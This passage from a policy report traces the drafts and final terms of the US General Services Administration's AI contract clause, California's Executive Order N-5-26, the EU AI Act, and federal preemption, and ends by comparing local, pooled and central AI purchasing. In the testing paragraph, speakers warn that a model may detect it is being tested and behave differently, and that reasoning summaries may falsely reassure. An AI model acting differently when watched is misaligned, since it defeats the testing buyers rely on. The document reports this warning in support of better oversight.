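GSA at first allowed 14 days for comments, then extended the deadline to April 3. On June 17 it published a revised draft in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, under the title *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It invited comments on this draft until August 3.

The revised clause dropped the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the new license covered only the purposes of the contract and the product's commercially available features. An agency would get much the same product as other customers, usually with the product's filters in place. The clause now applied only when a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots,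 processed government data. It would not cover a predictive model that scored fraud risk, like the one in Michigan's unemployment system.

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists other protections that vendors gained. Trade secrets, including source code and model weights, are exempt, and the government must give written notice and a chance to fix a violation before ending a contract over the neutrality rules. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license but asked for a phased start and lighter duties. But the neutrality rules became stricter, requiring vendors to "ensure" compliance instead of making commercial efforts.

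The revised GSA clause drew more than 75 comments. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that the main dispute was over who should be responsible for a model that one company makes and another sells. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the clause would place duties on publishers of open models, which anyone can download and run, even if those publishers never saw government data.

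Both companies' arguments have merit, but if GSA had accepted both in full, no one would have been responsible for the model's errors. Cities face the same problem when they buy through a reseller.

Speakers at a GSA listening session in July raised problems with testing, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Some wanted the neutrality rules to use objective standards instead of undisclosed benchmarks. Others warned that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and that a summary of a model's reasoning may give false reassurance. A city that tests its own chatbot could run into both problems, so it should also check samples of real conversations.

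### The final terms

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that contracting officers could use it immediately and could choose to add it to existing contracts. The three versions differ on several points:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final terms |
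|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | Vendor provides AI or uses it in its work for the government | A language model processes government data, with exceptions for common products such as word processors | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, including document tools |
| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow the principles | Ensure compliance with the principles | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
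| Foreign AI | Banned | Use US-controlled models as much as possible | Foreign-control terms need not extend to fully open models |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Main contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for four roles | Terms extend to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Vendor pays reasonable costs for breaking neutrality rules | Same, up to a limit set by the contracting officer | Vendor pays at most 25% of the order |

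The final clause's scope affects AI that vendors add to software already in use. The June draft would have exempted a language model inside a word processor, but the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools if the language model is a material feature. It does not apply when the agency does not need or use that feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. An unwanted AI notetaker might therefore fall outside the clause until an employee starts using it.

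GSA resolved the supply chain dispute mostly in Nvidia's favor. The main contractor must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, and the clause applies to companies that handle government data. If a reseller sends an agency's questions to a model maker's servers, the model maker handles government data and should be bound by the terms. If the reseller runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the model's publisher has no obligations under the clause. The clause has an advantage over a city's contract because a reseller that wants federal business must get the model maker to agree to the terms, but this works only if the model maker wants that business too.

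Vendors must also tell the federal government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less accurate. The District of Columbia's addendum gives vendors 30 days to update their FactSheet after a substantive change. The federal wording lets the vendor decide whether a change is material, and notice after seven days may come too late for a person who has received a wrong answer about benefits.

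The government may suspend a product at any time. It may also test for "unsolicited ideological content," although most of the neutrality language has gone. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports reactions to this compromise. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar cited earlier, said "hallelujah" to the removal of most of the neutrality rules. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supported testing for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought an official could still use the remaining wording to pressure a vendor, though less easily than before.

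Tillipman had also proposed a test for which records of the government's AI use deserve protection. The final definition closely resembles it and covers records that reveal how the government works, even if they do so only in combination. For example, a log showing that a police department had suddenly asked a chatbot 300 questions about one neighborhood could reveal an investigation without containing a suspect's name. Cities could use the same definition in their own contracts.

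Companies and advocacy groups can both change a central clause when the buyer publishes drafts and takes comments. It is not yet clear whether the clause makes products safer. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6, so agencies have had little time to enforce it.

The False Claims Act gives the federal government an enforcement tool that an ordinary city contract does not create. The government can recover triple damages from contractors that knowingly submit false claims for payment, and whistleblowers can sue on its behalf. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new cases on all subjects in fiscal year 2025. Baker Botts thought the March draft exposed vendors to suits under the Act because White House guidance describes compliance with the neutrality principles as material to payment. The final clause has far fewer of those rules, but a vendor that falsely said it did not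 train on government data could still run a serious risk.

### Whether cities inherit the federal terms

A city might get GSA's clause if it orders from GSA's schedule, where federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology, but not if it signs its own contract with a vendor. The March draft defined "Government" as any body authorized to obtain procurement services through GSA under two sections of federal law, one of which covers state and local buyers. A city planning to use the schedule should check whether its order includes the clause and whether the definition still covers the city. If the definition doesn't, residents' questions to the city's chatbot may not count as protected government data.

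Vendors may also extend the federal protections to other customers, but the drafts made it easy not to. The drafts required vendors to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, which vendors could do by offering a separate government version of a product. They could sell that version to cities at a higher price, or not offer it to them.

The clause is public, however, so any city can copy it. A city lawyer who asks for seven days' notice of a harmful model change can point out that the vendor already gives federal agencies that notice. This answers the common objection that a request is technically impossible, though a vendor may still say a small contract isn't worth the trouble.

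### California's executive order

California's governor responded to the federal changes with *Executive Order N-5-26*, signed on March 30, 2026. The order gave two state departments until July 28 to recommend new certifications for companies that want to do business with the state. Vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content (such as child sexual abuse material), harmful bias, and civil rights violations (including unlawful surveillance).

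Unlike most of the local requirements described so far, these certifications cover a company's policies against misuse of its technology rather than the error rate of the product the state is buying. A company could truthfully attest that it has a bias policy and still sell a chatbot that gives worse answers in Spanish. The order also calls only for recommendations, and a certification binds no vendor until the state puts it into its contracts. California already dropped one vendor disclosure form in 2025.

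Requiring a company-wide certification may also be legally riskier than requiring a test of the product, because the market participant doctrine best protects conditions on a state's own purchase.

The order requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, the departments will issue guidance so that state agencies can keep buying from the company. This can preserve part of its market, so the company would lose less business by refusing a federal demand to remove a safeguard. The guidance cannot cancel the federal designation or make a federal agency buy from the company.

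The order may not have led to California's June agreement with Anthropic, but together they show that a federal exclusion does not have to determine what states and cities buy.

The order also requires officials to recommend ways to keep state bodies from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Relying on a court's finding protects vendors from arbitrary blacklisting, but it also means the state might keep buying from a company for years while a lawsuit continues.

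The order applies to state bodies and does not mention cities, counties or school districts. These local agencies could benefit from the certifications by buying through state-negotiated contracts, as Sacramento does. The order also calls for a toolkit on collecting less data, with contract provisions and checklists. A small city could copy these without joining a state contract. Otherwise, Fresno or Cupertino would have to write the same terms into its own purchase.

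### Standards that apply whoever the buyer is

The EU's AI Act places duties on vendors of high-risk systems even if no customer asks for them. These include many systems that help decide who gets public benefits, score students' exams or assist the police. Vendors must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. They must also tell customers how accurate the system is, report serious incidents to the authorities, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

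The EU AI Act covers nearly everything local buyers ask about, but it leaves out the numerical limits. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, for example, without setting a maximum error rate for each use. The buyer still has to choose that rate and can put it in the annex to the EU's model clauses. Vendors of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so buyers still have reason to test those systems. An ordinary office chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk category, so its buyer gets far less from the Act.

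The timing of these duties is also uncertain. The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and policing, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Before relying on the Act, a city should check which date currently applies to its type of system. Until that date, it has to write the duties it wants vendors to meet into its contract.

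American cities have no rights under the EU's AI Act, but a vendor that prepares documentation for European customers could send it to a US city with little extra work. GSA's early drafts discouraged this kind of overlap between jurisdictions. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) notes that vendors would have had to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with outside rules such as the Act or US state laws. The June draft kept a similar requirement. A vendor could still follow a state's bias rules, but it might hesitate if it had to report this to a federal buyer that treated some bias work as ideological.

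The United States has relied more on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

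These commitments cover companies that small resellers and single cities can hardly influence. If the auditors publish useful results, a city could ask resellers to use only models that passed. But an audit of a company's internal controls would not measure how well a reading tutor understands a school's pupils, or require a police vendor to keep its first drafts. The announced steps also do not set terms for local data, human review of a benefits decision or the logs a city receives. Because the commitments are voluntary, a city that wants to rely on them should write the relevant ones into its own contract.

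### What federal preemption would leave open

Many state officials would prefer a law to thousands of contract negotiations, but the federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws. In his executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous, and told White House advisers to draft a federal bill that would preempt conflicting state laws.

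The order said the draft bill should not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on "State government procurement and use of AI." This suggests that even an administration hostile to state AI regulation accepts that a state may choose what it buys. But this exception applies only to the people drafting the bill, and Congress can ignore it. The phrase also does not expressly mention cities or school districts. A city would argue that it counts as part of the state's government for this purpose, which is plausible but not certain.

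The wording of any federal statute would therefore matter a great deal. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state and local AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban would have covered any "law or regulation" of a state or its political subdivisions, including cities. A city ordinance requiring a clause in every AI contract would fit that phrase much more clearly than a clause in one chatbot contract.

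The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that a draft bill Anthropic had shared in Congress would override some state laws. The company said the wording was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it. For local buyers, the best version of any such bill would explicitly let states and their subdivisions set conditions on AI they buy or use.

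The exception for "use" could matter as much as the one for procurement. California's SB 524, the law on AI-written police reports, mostly regulates what police departments do, but it also put pressure on Axon, a vendor. A state could defend such a law as a rule for its own public bodies. States may therefore be able to keep one of their most effective ways to influence vendors even if Congress stops them from regulating private sales.

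Federal purchasing could still undermine state rules without formally preempting them. Baker Botts notes that GSA could require vendors to abandon a bias program as a condition of federal contracts, and a vendor might then drop the program everywhere. The final clause reduces that risk by removing most of the neutrality rules. Federal grants create another risk, since a city that depends on federal money may hesitate to use a freedom it legally has.

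Local agencies can therefore probably still set purchasing conditions where they are barred from regulating, at least when those conditions concern the product they are buying. This power is narrower than regulation. A city can refuse to buy a chatbot that has not passed a test in Spanish, but it cannot stop a private landlord from using the same chatbot with Spanish-speaking tenants.

### Comparing the four approaches

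The evidence for this comparison is mostly single cases, so another agency or vendor could have a different experience. HTI-1, the federal rule that required labels for predictive AI in hospital software, is the main US example of a central standard here.

| | Local buying | Pooled buying | Central buying | Central standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Usually weak: vendors refused to give large cities accuracy figures by demographic group | Strong for shared terms: districts and vendors signed over 222,000 student privacy agreements | Very strong but not decisive: Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost federal customers | Strong: record vendors risked losing certification under HTI-1 |
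| Expertise | Uneven: only interviewees in cities of over 500,000 people described testing systems themselves | Shared: GovAI Coalition members spent hundreds of hours on templates | Can attract outside help: GSA's data definition resembles a scholar's proposal | Written once for everyone: HTI-1 listed 31 items for vendors to disclose |
| Speed | Can be fast: Axon sent Frederick, Colorado, custom search code within days | Slow to write but quick to join: about 70% of Utah's school agreements needed no new negotiation | GSA's clause took over seven months from draft to effective date | Can be slow: the AI label in a 2023 rule became mandatory in January 2025 |
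| Fit to local use | Best: one city devised its own measures for its gunshot detector | Good for common duties: the school agreement covers privacy but not accuracy | Mixed: GSA's clause covers data well but leaves out predictive AI | A baseline: English hospitals still have to check AI note-taking in their own clinics |
| Enforcement | Fragile: data promises to Los Angeles schools depended on a startup that collapsed | Uneven: 52% of tested Utah apps with agreements collected data they did not permit | Strong powers, uneven monitoring: Michigan officials missed 54% of expected reports in a sample | Strong penalties can exist, but suppliers in England sold noncompliant note-taking tools |
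| Exposure to political reversal | Limited to one place: Chicago dropped ShotSpotter while other cities kept their contracts | Spread among members: the GovAI Coalition is becoming independent of San José | High: GSA can rescind its clause, and California dropped its vendor form | High: the repeal of the HTI-1 label takes effect less than two years after vendors had to provide it |
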